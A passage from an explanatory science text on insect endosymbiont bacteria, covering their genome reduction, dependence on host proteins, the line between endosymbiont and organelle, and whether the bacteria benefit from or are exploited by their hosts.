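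*Buchnera*'s proteins evolve rapidly, and some of the changes that look like damage accumulated through drift may instead have spread because they helped the bacteria carrying them outgrow their neighbours. To find out how many, researchers would have to measure each mutation's effect on both the bacterium and the aphid, which they have done for only a handful.

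## Loss of autonomy: what the bacteria can no longer do

A bacterium is autonomous to the extent that it can maintain and copy itself with its own genes. To do this, it must build the membranes that enclose it, move molecules across them, copy its DNA, make proteins, and adjust gene activity when conditions change. Endosymbionts lose these abilities at different stages of genome reduction. Some can no longer make a membrane but still appear to have a complete set of genes for making proteins.

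### Two thresholds

McCutcheon and colleagues arranged bacteria with small genomes by genome size and marked which genes each one had kept. They looked at genes for making proteins and for the cell envelope, which consists of a bacterium's membranes and wall, and left out genes that serve the host, such as those for making amino acids.

Almost all endosymbionts with genomes below about 400 kb have lost the ability to build an envelope and control what crosses it. The genes for these two functions tend to disappear together, probably because a cell that cannot make a membrane also has trouble placing transport proteins in one. Below about 200 kb, genes for making proteins, which nearly all other bacteria keep, start to disappear too. McCutcheon's team calls bacteria below this second threshold tipping-point endosymbionts. This group includes *Carsonella*, *Sulcia*, *Tremblaya*, *Nasuia*, *Hodgkinia*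 and *Vidania*, but not *Buchnera*.

*Nardonella*, which lives in weevils, has a genome of 200 to 230 kb, just above the second threshold. Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues (2024) report in *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* that it has lost its genes for making membrane lipids and most of those for moving proteins across membranes. It still has small but apparently complete sets of genes for copying DNA and making proteins.

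The thresholds are approximate. Some bacteria that are not insect endosymbionts lose many envelope genes at 600 to 700 kb, and a few of the genomes in the comparison were drafts. Because the comparison is between living species, it only suggests the order in which any one lineage lost its abilities. But tipping-point endosymbionts come from five major groups of bacteria whose last common ancestor lived more than three billion years ago. These groups reached a similar state independently, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one lineage's history.

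The loss of genes for copying and repairing DNA has no such clear threshold. *Parallel evolution of Bacteroidota as long-term endosymbionts of insects* (Choi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 symbiont genomes from scale insects, sap feeders that include mealybugs. The symbionts belonged to ten lineages that had entered these insects independently. Those with genomes below 320 kb had lost many key genes for copying and repairing DNA, and some with genomes above 700 kb had started to lose them. All 21 had kept the same 114 protein-coding genes. About three quarters of these help the cell copy, read or translate its genetic information, and a fifth help make amino acids.

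### Membranes without genes to make them

The envelope of a bacterium such as *E. coli* has an inner membrane, a mesh-like wall of peptidoglycan, and an outer membrane. Tipping-point endosymbionts have no recognisable genes for making any of these parts, or for making membrane lipids. Yet electron microscope images show that they have membranes, and many have three. The inner two probably descend from the bacterium's own, and the outermost comes from the host. The cells are often large, irregular blobs, unlike the rods and spheres of their free-living ancestors.

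The lipids most likely come from the insect cell. Mitochondria get some of their lipids at membrane contact sites, where two membranes lie very close together and proteins pass lipids between them. Leprich, Aaron and colleagues (2026), in *A bacterial endosymbiont with a highly reduced genome forms extensive membrane contact*, looked for similar sites around *Tremblaya*. They used a beam of ions to shave away an entire mealybug cell in thin layers, photographed each new surface with an electron microscope, and used the images to map the cell's contents in three dimensions.

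About 53% of the cell's mitochondria touched *Tremblaya*. The two membranes lay close together at these points, and the bridge-like structures between them resembled known contact sites. Some mitochondria were extensively wrapped in membranes associated with *Tremblaya*. The mitochondria that touched *Tremblaya* were larger than the rest, and their folded inner membranes, where they produce energy, took up a greater share of their volume.

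Images show the contacts but cannot show molecules moving, so the supply of lipids through the contacts is an inference. The differences between mitochondria are also hard to interpret. A larger mitochondrion is more likely to touch something by chance, although its size would not explain why it has proportionally more inner membrane. To settle whether the bacterium receives lipids this way, researchers would have to label lipids in the insect cell and follow them into the bacterium.

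Some endosymbionts also lack genes for the transporters that would move nutrients across their membranes. In some sap-feeding insects, the host places amino acid transporters in the outermost membrane around the bacteria, but nutrients must still cross the two inner ones. Most amino acids are charged or too large to cross a membrane unaided at a useful rate. *Carsonella* in the carrot psyllid has genes to make at least six essential amino acids but none for transporters, according to *Genomes of the Bacterial Endosymbionts of Carrot Psyllid Trioza apicalis Suggest Complementary*. The insects survive on such bacteria, so the amino acids must get out, but McCutcheon and colleagues list the route across the inner membranes as unknown.

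### Making proteins with missing parts

To make a protein, a cell first copies a gene into messenger RNA. A ribosome then reads the message one codon at a time. For each codon, a small molecule called a transfer RNA brings the matching amino acid, and the ribosome adds it to the growing chain. Before this can happen, an enzyme called an aminoacyl-tRNA synthetase must attach the correct amino acid to the transfer RNA, a step called charging. Cells generally use a different synthetase for each amino acid.

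Genes for the machinery that makes proteins take up much of a very small genome. *Highly Reduced Complementary Genomes of Dual Bacterial Symbionts in the Mulberry Psyllid* reports that they account for 33.2% of the protein-coding genes in the psyllid's *Carsonella*, compared with 2.5% for copying and repairing DNA. Even so, most tipping-point endosymbionts lack parts of this machinery. *Stable nutritional endosymbiosis across cryptic diversity of a leafhopper species complex* found only eight genes for the enzymes that attach amino acids to tRNAs in the *Sulcia* of one group of leafhoppers, while related strains have eleven.

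One cicada endosymbiont lacks the transfer RNA genes for eight amino acids, including leucine, valine and serine. Its genes still contain codons for all eight, so it must get the missing transfer RNAs from elsewhere. The host's transfer RNAs differ from bacterial ones and work poorly with bacterial enzymes. McCutcheon and colleagues know of no case in which a bacterial transfer RNA gene has moved into a host's nucleus and its product has returned to an endosymbiont or organelle.

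The charging enzymes may be easier to replace. An insect cell already makes one set for its own proteins and another for its mitochondria, and the mitochondrial set is often bacterial in origin. An endosymbiont might import enzymes from either set, or it might import transfer RNAs that the host has already charged. Nobody has yet shown which happens.

Some tipping-point endosymbionts have also lost the genes for as many as 20 of the roughly 50 ribosomal proteins that bacteria generally have. Their ribosomes may work without these proteins, or host proteins may have replaced them, as has happened in mitochondria. Determining the structure of one of these ribosomes would show which explanation is right.

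*Cerorastrobacter*, the symbiont with the most degraded genome in Choi and colleagues' study, has no gene for any release factor, a type of protein that had seemed indispensable. Release factors recognise the stop codons that mark the end of a protein. *Cerorastrobacter* uses one of the three usual stop codons to specify the amino acid tryptophan, but it still uses the other two as stops. A second bacterium in the same insect or the host may supply a release factor.

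The proteins these bacteria still make can also be unusual. Endosymbiont DNA tends to be rich in the bases adenine and thymine, which favours amino acids whose codons contain them. In *Zinderia*, lysine, isoleucine and asparagine make up almost half of the amino acids in its proteins, compared with about 15% in an average bacterium. Endosymbiont proteins are probably less stable than those of free-living relatives, which may be one reason the bacteria tolerate heat less well than their hosts.

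### Copying DNA and regulating genes

*E. coli* has more than 30 genes for copying its DNA, while Michalik and colleagues found between two and eight in *Vidania*. The strains with the fewest have kept *dnaE*, which codes for the part of the enzyme that builds the new DNA strand, and *dnaQ*, which codes for another part of that enzyme. They have lost the genes for starting the process and for separating the two strands. Since *Vidania* still copies its DNA, Michalik's team infers that host proteins probably start or control the process. Choi and colleagues suggest that another symbiont could also supply some of the missing parts. Both explanations are based on missing genes, and no one has yet found the replacement proteins inside *Vidania*.

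The ability to regulate genes weakens well before a genome becomes this small. A free-living bacterium switches genes on and off with transcription factors, proteins that bind near a gene and change how often the cell reads it. RNA polymerase, the enzyme that reads genes, also needs a part called a sigma factor to find where a gene starts. *E. coli* has seven sigma factors, which recognise different sets of genes. Rangel-Chávez, Galán-Vásquez and colleagues (2021), in *RNA polymerases in strict endosymbiont bacteria with extreme genome reduction show distinct*, examined 37 genomes of *Carsonella*, *Hodgkinia*, *Nasuia* and *Tremblaya*, endosymbionts that have one sigma factor and no transcription factors. Even *Buchnera*, with a much larger genome, seems to have only a limited ability to change its gene activity when its surroundings change.

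The RNA polymerase has also eroded. Its parts are on average 16% shorter than those of *E. coli*, and some strains of *Hodgkinia* have no gene for one part that was thought essential. Rangel-Chávez and colleagues used computer models of the proteins to predict which start signals each polymerase can still recognise. *Nasuia*'s seems able to recognise the same main signals as *E. coli*'s, while most *Hodgkinia* strains can probably no longer bind one of them. These predictions need testing with the actual enzymes. If they are right, some of these bacteria read their genes with little control over when or how much, and rely on the insect to keep conditions steady.

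### Two genomes of about 50 kb

Michalik and colleagues' planthopper study shows how far these losses can go. The team collected 149 planthopper species around the world between 2004 and 2021 and sequenced DNA from the insects' abdomens or bacteriomes. This yielded 131 complete genomes of *Sulcia* and *Vidania*, about half from each. To find genes that standard software misses, the team searched with its own reference sets and updated them after every round.

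The two smallest genomes belong to *Vidania*. One, from a planthopper of the genus *Saccharosydne*, has 50,141 base pairs and 68 protein-coding genes with identified functions. The other, from *Malenia bosnica*, has 52,460 base pairs and 62 such genes. Their hosts belong to two superfamilies that separated about 263 million years ago, and relatives of both hosts carry *Vidania* with much larger genomes. The two genomes must therefore have shrunk independently from an ancestral genome about three times as large.

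They ended up with very similar sets of genes. Both have the genes for ribosomal RNA, 35 or 38 ribosomal proteins, a few parts of the enzymes that copy and read DNA, and one or two genes for general metabolism. Both can make phenylalanine but have lost the pathways for the other six essential amino acids their ancestor could make. Neither has any genes for charging transfer RNAs.

The similarity suggests that selection preserved the same genes in both lineages, because random losses from a set of at least 169 genes would probably not have left such similar sets. Michalik's team thinks the two strains may have reached the limit of reduction for this kind of partnership. But two cases are weak evidence of a limit, especially since hosts of both strains have also lost *Sulcia*.

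Some losses are less certain than others. The software found transfer RNA genes in the *Malenia* strain but none in the *Saccharosydne* strain, where they may have become unrecognisable. Across all the *Vidania* genomes, the team also found 86 possible genes that resembled nothing in the protein database it searched, and it left them out of the comparison. Some may be functional, so the true totals could be higher than the 68 and 62 genes identified.

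Phenylalanine is probably the last nutrient these strains provide because insects convert it to tyrosine, which they use to harden and darken their outer covering, the cuticle. The *Vidania* of the cave-dwelling planthopper *Meenoplus skotinophilus* is the only strain in the study to have lost the phenylalanine pathway. It still makes lysine, another component of cuticle. Michalik and colleagues suspect that an insect in a cave has less need for a hard, dark cuticle, although one species is not enough evidence to establish this.

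### When another gene can go

In a genome this small, selection among the insects largely protects the remaining genes from Muller's ratchet. Michalik and colleagues therefore argue that further losses usually follow a change in the insect's circumstances. They name three conditions under which an endosymbiont can lose another gene:

1. Another microbe in the insect supplies the same function.
2. A change in the host's way of life makes the function unnecessary.
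3. The host acquires the gene itself.

Evidence for the first two comes from the planthoppers. In the two species with the smallest *Vidania* genomes, the team found other bacteria, *Tokpelaia* in one and *Sphingomonas* in the other, with largely complete sets of genes for making amino acids. These bacteria could have taken over amino acid production from both *Vidania* and the missing *Sulcia*. Diet may also have contributed. *Malenia* belongs to the family Derbidae, whose young feed on fungi instead of sap. The young of the closely related family Achilidae also feed on fungi, and *Vidania* has lost many genes in at least one lineage of that family too.

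The explanation does not cover every case. For most other derbids, the team could not find replacements for a large share of the lost genes. In the cave planthopper, it found none of the genes from the nine amino acid pathways that the symbionts no longer provide. The replacements may be in microbes elsewhere in the insect's body, or the insect may get those nutrients from food. The data also do not show whether the new microbe or diet came before the loss, as it must have if it made the loss possible.

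The same reasoning explains why an endosymbiont that does very little may still be necessary. *Retention of an Endosymbiont for the Production of a Single Molecule* (Garber, Garcia de la Filia Molina and colleagues, 2024) describes a mealybug with three endosymbionts. One of them has a 281 kb genome, and its only nutritional contribution is carbamoyl phosphate, a molecule that is needed to build arginine and that neither the insect nor the other two endosymbionts can produce. As long as no other partner can make it, selection among the insects should protect the two genes responsible.

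### Host proteins inside the bacteria

The third condition, in which the host acquires the gene, is better documented in other insects. Over millions of years, genes from various bacteria have become part of sap feeders' chromosomes. Most of these genes did not come from the endosymbionts that now benefit from them. The pea aphid has 12 genes of bacterial origin, none from *Buchnera*, and seven are highly active in the cells that house *Buchnera*.

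A host gene can be active without its protein reaching the bacterium. To find out whether the protein gets there, researchers make antibodies that bind to it, attach a visible label and look for the label under a microscope. Sørensen and colleagues review such evidence from the pea aphid, the citrus mealybug, the red palm weevil and cereal weevils.

Researchers have found the protein RlpA4, made from one of the pea aphid's acquired genes, inside *Buchnera* cells. Its exact function is unknown. In another study, researchers separated the bacteria from the insect cells and catalogued their proteins, but found no aphid protein that was reliably concentrated in *Buchnera*. They detected only 1,940 of the aphid's 34,616 predicted proteins, so they could have missed many. Still, the result suggests that *Buchnera* does not import host proteins on a large scale.

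The citrus mealybug provides stronger evidence that an imported protein does a job the bacterium can no longer do. Its endosymbiont *Tremblaya* contains a second bacterium, *Moranella*, which has a peptidoglycan wall although it lacks some of the genes to make one. The mealybug has the missing genes, which its ancestors acquired from other bacteria. Researchers found one of the resulting proteins, MurF, inside *Moranella* at a much higher concentration than in the surrounding insect cell. MurF must cross five membranes to get there. A short tag at one end probably gets it through the first, but how it crosses the other four is unknown.

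In the red palm weevil, *Nardonella* makes tyrosine for the insect but lacks the gene for the last step. *Host-Encoded Aminotransferase Import into the Endosymbiotic Bacteria Nardonella of Red Palm Weevil* found two weevil enzymes that can perform this step inside the bacteria. The weevil makes less tyrosine when researchers suppress the genes for these enzymes. Sørensen and colleagues want further experiments to confirm that the enzymes enter the bacteria.

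Hosts also make proteins that enter the bacteria and control them. Cereal weevils make ColA, a small protein that can kill bacteria at high doses. It enters their endosymbiont, *Sodalis pierantonius*, and helps limit where the bacteria live and how they grow. This bacterium joined the weevils about 20 million years ago and still has a genome of about 4,510 kb, so a host can begin to control an endosymbiont long before it has lost most of its genes.

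Sørensen and colleagues use such cases to suggest how dependence on host proteins could begin. In their account, the host first sends proteins into the bacterium to control it. Later, one of these proteins happens to do the same job as a bacterial protein. Selection to keep the bacterium's own gene then weakens, mutations disable the gene, and the bacterium can no longer live without the imported protein. If the host evolves a general way to label proteins for delivery, the bacterium can lose many more genes in the same way. Each step has parallels in living organisms, but researchers have not traced the whole sequence in any insect.

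### What the smallest self-sufficient cell has

The bacterium with the designed 531 kb genome also depends on its surroundings, because it gets its nutrients from the rich broth it lives in. But it makes its own proteins and uses them to copy its DNA and maintain its membrane.

Genome size is only a rough guide to autonomy. The pea aphid's *Buchnera* cannot grow alone, even though its genome is larger than an artificial genome designed to let a cell grow. *Buchnera*'s genes are those that survived inside an aphid, and many of them help make nutrients for the aphid.

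Sørensen and colleagues distinguish between metabolically and genetically integrated endosymbionts. A metabolically integrated endosymbiont receives only small molecules from its host, so in theory it could live outside the host if someone supplied the right ones. A genetically integrated endosymbiont also needs proteins that the host makes from its own genes. A nutrient broth would not be enough for it, because those proteins have to be inside the cell or in its membranes.

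It is unclear whether *Buchnera* is genetically integrated. The smallest *Vidania* strains almost certainly are, because they have no enzymes of their own for charging transfer RNAs and need such enzymes to make any protein. This is an inference, but it is hard to see how the bacteria could otherwise survive.

### Endosymbiont or organelle

The bacterial ancestors of mitochondria entered another cell more than 1.5 billion years ago, and mitochondria now depend on the host for most of their proteins. The most gene-rich mitochondria still code for 66 proteins, slightly more than the 62 identified in the *Vidania* of *Malenia*. According to Science in Poland's *Polish scientists identify smallest known bacterial genomes*, chloroplasts, which also descend from bacteria, typically have genomes of 120 to 160 kb. That is more than twice the size of the smallest *Vidania* genomes.

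The clearest known difference between insect endosymbionts and mitochondria is in how proteins get in. Most proteins bound for a mitochondrion carry a tag at one end. A receptor on the outer membrane recognises the tag and passes the protein to a channel, and further channels in the inner membrane let it through or insert it there. The machinery bacteria use to export proteins cannot simply run in reverse, so the ancestors of mitochondria had to evolve new channels. Researchers have not found an equivalent system in any insect endosymbiont.

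*What's in a name?* (Gruber, 2019) reviews several tests that biologists have proposed for when an endosymbiont becomes an organelle. Thomas Cavalier-Smith and John Lee's 1985 test requires that genes have moved from the endosymbiont to the host's nucleus and that their products return to the endosymbiont. Eva Nowack's test requires that the endosymbiont has lost genes and needs imported host proteins to survive and multiply, though the genes for those proteins need not have come from the endosymbiont. The endosymbiont must also benefit the host and pass from parent to offspring.

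Gruber proposes a different test based on inheritance. Two partners are still separate species if their populations can exchange genes or split into new species independently of each other. Once these processes are fully coupled, he would give the pair one species name and call the smaller partner an organelle. The test doesn't require knowing how proteins enter the bacterium. Patrick Keeling and John Archibald doubt that any line between endosymbiont and organelle will be completely unambiguous, because genetic, cellular and metabolic integration can each advance to a different degree.

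The tests give different results for the same bacterium:

| Test | Mitochondria | *Buchnera* of the pea aphid | Smallest *Vidania* strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes have moved to the host's nucleus and their products return | Yes | No working example found | Unknown |
| Survival depends on imported host proteins | Yes | Not shown; one imported protein known | Very likely, but no imported protein identified |
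| Inheritance and the formation of new species are coupled to the host's | Yes | Probably | Probably |

The last row applies Gruber's test to what is known about how the bacteria are inherited. Both pass only from mother to offspring, and *Vidania*'s family tree strictly follows that of its hosts. Some planthoppers have lost *Vidania* and now live with other microbes, which suggests that insect and bacterium are still separable. That does not by itself rule out calling *Vidania* an organelle, because at least one single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, has lost its mitochondria, and mitochondria in other species are still considered organelles.

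Some biologists already call an insect endosymbiont an organelle. Williams, in *When Is an Endosymbiont an Organelle?*, described the discovery of MurF in *Moranella* as a sign that the bacterium is "practically speaking, an organelle". Reyes-Prieto and colleagues instead coined the term symbionelle for insect endosymbionts with genomes too small for even a theoretical minimal cell. They distinguished these from organelles partly because mitochondria and chloroplasts evolved in single-celled organisms and divide in step with the host cell.

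Whether a bacterium counts as an organelle depends little on genome size, as two recently recognised organelles show. The chromatophore, which carries out photosynthesis in the amoeba *Paulinella*, has a genome of about 1,000 kb. The nitroplast, which turns nitrogen gas into a usable form inside a marine alga, has one of about 1,400 kb. Both have far more genes than *Buchnera*, but researchers have found hundreds of host proteins inside each. *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A and their algal* calls protein import a defining feature of an organelle. For the nitroplast, it also cites the reduced genome and division in step with the alga's other organelles.

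By that standard, the smallest *Vidania* strains are hard to classify mainly because no one has catalogued the proteins inside them. The chromatophore and the nitroplast belong to single-celled organisms that researchers can grow in large numbers, but *Vidania* lives in a small organ of a wild insect, often a little-studied species, so collecting enough clean material is much harder. If researchers found many planthopper proteins inside *Vidania*, it would be an organelle by Nowack's test.

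### How small a genome can become

Mitochondria also suggest how much further an endosymbiont's genome could shrink. The most reduced mitochondrial genomes known have genes for only two ribosomal RNAs and two proteins. Michalik and colleagues cite a theoretical limit of three genes for a genome that persists over the long term: two for ribosomal RNAs and one for a protein useful to the host. The host would have to supply everything else. The ribosomal RNA genes have to stay because the endosymbiont needs ribosomes to make that protein, and no known host has taken over production of the RNAs.

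The three-gene limit applies to the genome, not the structure that contains it. If the host took over the last protein as well, the ribosome would have nothing left to make, and the remaining DNA would serve no purpose. This seems to have happened in some organelles descended from mitochondria. *The Nitroplast and Its Relatives Support a Universal Model of Features Predicting* notes that these organelles have no DNA at all. They persist because the host's genes code for all of their proteins.

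## Benefit: whether the bacteria gain from living in the insect

Biologists usually call the partnership between aphids and *Buchnera* a mutualism, a relationship in which both partners gain. The aphid's gain is easy to show, because it cannot reproduce without *Buchnera*, but the bacterium's gain is mostly assumed. Garcia and Gerardo (2014), in *The symbiont side of symbiosis*, point out that researchers routinely compare hosts with and without their microbes but rarely compare the microbes with and without their hosts, even in well-studied partnerships.

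In evolutionary biology, an organism gains when its fitness increases, meaning that it leaves more descendants. Bacteria reproduce by dividing, so their fitness is usually measured by how fast their population grows. Whether *Buchnera* gains from living in an aphid depends on what its fitness there is compared with.

### Three baselines

One possible baseline is *Buchnera*'s free-living ancestor. *Buchnera* has clearly lost abilities that this ancestor had, but nobody can say whether it has gained in descendants, because there is no record of the ancestor's numbers or growth rate. It is also unknown how the lineage would have fared if it had stayed outside insects. Most bacterial lineages alive at the time have probably died out, so *Buchnera*'s surviving lineage may have done better than average.

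*Buchnera* can also be compared with its free-living relatives alive today. Its population doubles between 11 and 12 times over the weeks an aphid takes to develop, from about 1,800 cells in the egg to 5.6 million in the mature insect. *E. coli* can double that many times in about four hours in a rich broth, although it divides far more slowly in a gut, where food is short. *Buchnera* lives only in aphids, in nearly all of the roughly 5,000 species, whereas *E. coli* lives in many kinds of animals and survives for a while outside them. *Buchnera* grows more slowly than its relatives and in fewer places, but it has a steady food supply and few competitors.

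The remaining baseline is how present-day *Buchnera* fares when removed from the aphid. It dies, so by this standard all of its fitness depends on the insect.

Of the three tests, the removal test gives the most favourable answer but is the least informative about whether the bacteria ever gained from the partnership. Hoang, Salguero-Gómez and colleagues (2024), in *The impacts of host association and perturbation on symbiont fitness*, warn that when a symbiont cannot live alone, its dependence distorts any measure of its benefit, and that such dependence may not require an exchange of benefits.

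An organism can come to need a partner without gaining from it. Some plasmids, small rings of DNA inside bacteria, carry genes for a long-lasting toxin and a short-lived antidote. A cell with the plasmid keeps making both and survives. If a daughter cell fails to inherit the plasmid, its antidote runs out first and the toxin kills it. The cell needs the plasmid only because the plasmid's toxin is already in it. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, use the term addictive symbiosis for partnerships in which the partners have come to need each other while one or both do no better than before, or even worse.

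Dependence can also arise without any poison. The textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* (2022) describes how this might have happened with mitochondria, if the bacterium that became the mitochondrion started as a parasite. The host would come to need the bacterium if it lost an important function that the bacterium could still perform. The bacterium could no longer leave once a single essential gene had moved from its DNA to the host's. Together the two cells would do the same work as before, slightly less efficiently. Such losses are most likely in small populations, where genetic drift is stronger.

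Much of the disagreement about whether endosymbionts benefit from living in insects comes from people using different baselines. Removing an endosymbiont from its insect doesn't show whether its ancestors gained by entering one, because the endosymbiont has since lost the genes it would need to live outside.

### The argument that hosts exploit their symbionts

In 2017 the biologists Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon challenged the habit of treating endosymbiosis as mutually beneficial, arguing in part that harm and benefit depend on the point of reference. Keeling's laboratory also helped study *Polynucleobacter*, a freshwater bacterium that often lives inside the single-celled organism *Euplotes*. According to the University of British Columbia's *Hostage situation or harmony?* (2017), the host keeps the bacterium safe, but the bacterium gains no advantage and a new one eventually replaces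 it. Keeling compared its position to being on death row.

Garcia and Gerardo suggest that symbionts with no known benefit from the relationship may be closer to "prisoners or farmed crops" than to equal partners. Even if the symbionts grew faster inside the host, that would not prove they benefit. Ranching increases the number of cattle, but Garcia and Gerardo see no fitness benefit to the animals, because most go to slaughter before they breed.

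In *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019) argue that exploitation is a likely starting point for symbiosis. In a new partnership, each side does best by taking what the other offers and giving little back. Long-established partnerships have ways to prevent this. For example, some hosts cut off symbionts that contribute too little, and inheritance from mother to offspring ties the symbiont's success to the host's. But these safeguards are elaborate and take time to evolve, so they are unlikely to explain how most partnerships began. A partnership can start without them if the host captures a microbe and uses it.

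Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues draw on a model by Richard Law and Ulf Dieckmann in which exploitation comes to benefit both sides. The microbe can spend resources on defending itself against capture, or it can live inside the host and spend them on feeding it. In a made-up example, the microbe might grow at a rate of 1.0 where there are no hosts, 0.6 where hosts are common and it has to defend itself, and 0.7 inside a host. Where hosts are common, a captured microbe therefore grows faster than a free one. Selection on both host and microbe can then favour passing the microbe from parent to offspring, after which the microbe has little chance of getting out.

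By the standard definition this is a mutualism, since 0.7 is more than 0.6. Yet the microbe would do best in a world without the host, because the host also creates the danger it protects the microbe from. Whether the microbe has gained therefore depends on whether the baseline includes that danger.

Bacteria can also start out exploiting their hosts. According to a reconstruction cited by Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 32 of 42 bacterial symbionts that now benefit their hosts began as parasites and nine as mutualists, with one case unclear. Most of these bacteria would therefore have gained from their hosts at first, whatever happened to them later. *Buchnera* entered aphids too long ago for anyone to reconstruct whether it began as a parasite or a mutualist.

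### Symbionts that can still live alone

Researchers can test the exploitation argument where they can separate the partners. *Paramecium bursaria* is a single-celled pond organism that carries green algae called *Chlorella*. The algae use light to make sugar and pass an estimated 57% of the carbon they capture to the host, which supplies nitrogen in return. Each daughter cell inherits algae when the host divides, much as young aphids inherit *Buchnera*, but the algae can often live outside their host, which *Buchnera* cannot.

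Lowe, Minter and colleagues, in *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, measured the growth of hosts and their algae, together and apart, at different light levels. Hosts grew faster without algae in the dark, but much faster with them in bright light. The algae grew better alone at every light level, and the difference widened as the light got brighter. The host also changed the number of algae it carried, keeping most in dim light and fewer in darkness or bright light. In a mathematical model, this pattern gave the host the most carbon for each unit of nitrogen it used. The algae inside hosts also appeared to be short of nitrogen compared with free-living ones.

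This is good evidence of exploitation under laboratory conditions. In a pond, however, a host might protect its algae from animals that eat them and viruses that infect them. Microbiology Society's *Friends with benefits, or exploitation?* reports that the researchers raised the possibility of protection from predators and hoped to add predators to the experiment. If nearly all free algae in a pond get eaten, algae might still do better inside *Paramecium*, even though they grow more slowly there.

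The algae in reef-building corals show a larger difference. They double in about three days when free-living and in 70 to 100 days inside a coral, where they give the host around 95% of the sugars they make. In both cases the host encloses the algae in a membrane and so controls what reaches them. *Buchnera* also lives inside a host membrane, so the comparison is reasonable. But *Buchnera* has lived in aphids for so long that no experiment can measure how fast its free-living ancestors grew.

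The measured benefit of living in a host can depend on the surroundings used for comparison. Garcia and Gerardo describe an experiment with *Vibrio fischeri*, the glowing bacteria that bobtail squid keep in a light organ. Strains that were common in wild squid and strains that were rare were placed in young squid, filtered seawater and ordinary seawater. The common strains grew as well as the rare ones in the squid and in filtered water, but their numbers fell sharply in ordinary seawater, probably because other organisms ate or outcompeted them. Comparing the squid only with filtered water would have missed the benefit of living in a squid. The squid also expels about 95% of its bacteria every morning, and they can live on in the sea, so growth inside the animal adds to the population outside, whereas *Buchnera* cannot live outside its insect host.

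### The 2024 meta-analysis

Hoang and colleagues used a meta-analysis to combine measurements of this kind statistically across studies. They found 63 usable studies, published between 1994 and 2020, of symbionts that help their hosts in at least some conditions. Only 11 of these compared a symbiont's fitness with and without the host, and they yielded 20 effect sizes, or measured differences in fitness.

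For each of the 20 comparisons, the team subtracted the symbiont's fitness outside the partnership from its fitness within it, then divided the result by its fitness within it. On average, living with a host had no statistically significant effect (*p* = 0.531). Neither the type of host (animal, plant or single-celled organism) nor the size of the symbiont's genome made a detectable difference.

The result casts doubt on the assumption that symbionts generally gain, but it does not show that they gain nothing. The effects varied enormously between studies, and an average near zero could combine large gains with large losses. The studies used different measures of fitness, including cell counts, growth rates and the number of nodules on a root. Some compared the inside of a host with the outside, while others compared surroundings with and without a host present. The formula also gives losses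 more weight than gains. A symbiont that is twice as fit with its host scores +50%, while one that is half as fit scores −100%. The team later transformed the figures, which reduces this imbalance but does not remove it. If anything, the imbalance should have made a loss easier to detect, but the analysis found no significant loss either.

For insect endosymbionts, which species were sampled matters more than the average effect. The 63 studies covered 78 symbiont species, mostly bacteria, fungi and algae, and a few animals such as the worms that clean crayfish. But comparing a symbiont with and without its host requires measuring it outside the host. *Buchnera*, *Carsonella*, *Sulcia* and *Vidania* do not grow outside an insect, so none of the 20 effect sizes could have come from them. Hoang and colleagues list well-known partnerships that they had to leave out for this reason, involving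 35 symbiont species in 60 host species.

Entering zero for the missing measurement would give every obligate endosymbiont a gain of 100%, whether its host had sheltered it or trapped it. The meta-analysis therefore covers only symbionts that can still live outside their hosts, and these may differ from the rest in how much they benefit from their hosts. Studying newer partnerships would partly solve this problem. *Sodalis glossinidius* still grows in culture, so researchers could compare its growth inside and outside the tsetse fly. This would show what a bacterium gains or gives up early in a partnership, although laboratory broth is a poor substitute for its ancestors' habitat.

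### How hosts control bacterial numbers

Hoang and colleagues suggest that host control may explain why symbionts did not benefit overall. A host does best with just enough bacteria to supply what it needs, since every extra cell uses food. But a bacterium that divides faster leaves more descendants, at least in the short run. The best number for the host is therefore often lower than the number the bacteria would reach unchecked.

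Hosts can limit their bacteria by confining them to particular cells, restricting their nutrients, blocking their division or killing them. Tsetse flies make antimicrobial proteins in the cells that house their symbionts, and carpenter ants use an immune response to reduce the number of bacteria during development. Some legumes change the nitrogen-fixing bacteria in their root nodules so drastically that the bacteria can never divide again, so they continue to fix nitrogen for the plant but leave no descendants.

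The cereal weevil's endosymbiont, *Sodalis pierantonius*, multiplies in young adults while the insect is building its hard cuticle, which requires large amounts of an amino acid that the bacteria help to supply. Once the cuticle is complete, the weevil digests the bacteria in its gut tissue. The decline is slower in aphids, whose bacteriocytes die as the adult ages, along with the *Buchnera* inside them. Hoang and colleagues think such reductions probably benefit the host, because an older insect may no longer need what the bacteria make and still has to feed them.

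Their meta-analysis also compared younger with older hosts, using 42 effect sizes from 25 studies. Symbionts were more abundant in older hosts on average (*p* = 0.012), and the clearest difference was between juveniles and adults. In several studies, however, symbiont numbers peaked and then fell.

A population of bacteria may be stable even if the host is not restraining it. In a model of *Paramecium* and its algae, a difference between what the two need in order to grow was enough to keep the number of algae steady, with no special machinery. Symbionts might also limit themselves. *Modeling endosymbioses* (Souza, Solowiej-Wedderburn and colleagues, 2024) describes another model, in which such restraint evolves only if both partners benefit enough. When hosts gain a great deal, those without symbionts die out. The symbionts then have few empty hosts to move into and stay longer in the ones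 they have, so they lose more by overgrowing and harming a host. If a bacterium as reduced as *Buchnera* restrains its own growth, that would suggest shared interests. The digestion of bacteria in weevils looks much more like control by the host.

### Dead cells and surviving clones

Digestion kills the bacterial cell, but whether it harms the bacterial lineage depends on which cells die. Hoang, Morran and Gerardo (2019), in *Can a Symbiont (Also) Be Food?*, make this point about the fungus that some ants grow in their nests. The ants eat part of the fungus and carry another part to new nests. Since the whole crop is a clone, the surviving part carries the same genes as the part the ants ate. The bacteria inside a weevil are also nearly identical, and those in a female's ovaries survive to enter her eggs. The gut bacteria are related to them much as skin cells are to eggs and sperm. The lineage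 may therefore lose little when the gut bacteria are digested, and may gain a good deal from the weevil's well-built cuticle.

The same reasoning weakens the cattle analogy. If a pea aphid has 80 daughters and each receives about 1,800 *Buchnera* cells, then 144,000 cells pass on, under 3% of the 5.6 million that a mature aphid carries. The rest die with her or before her. Free-living bacteria do no better on average. In any population of constant size, each cell leaves on average one surviving descendant per generation, so half the cells produced by division die without dividing again. A low rate of survival is therefore normal for bacteria and does not by itself show whether the host is exploiting them.

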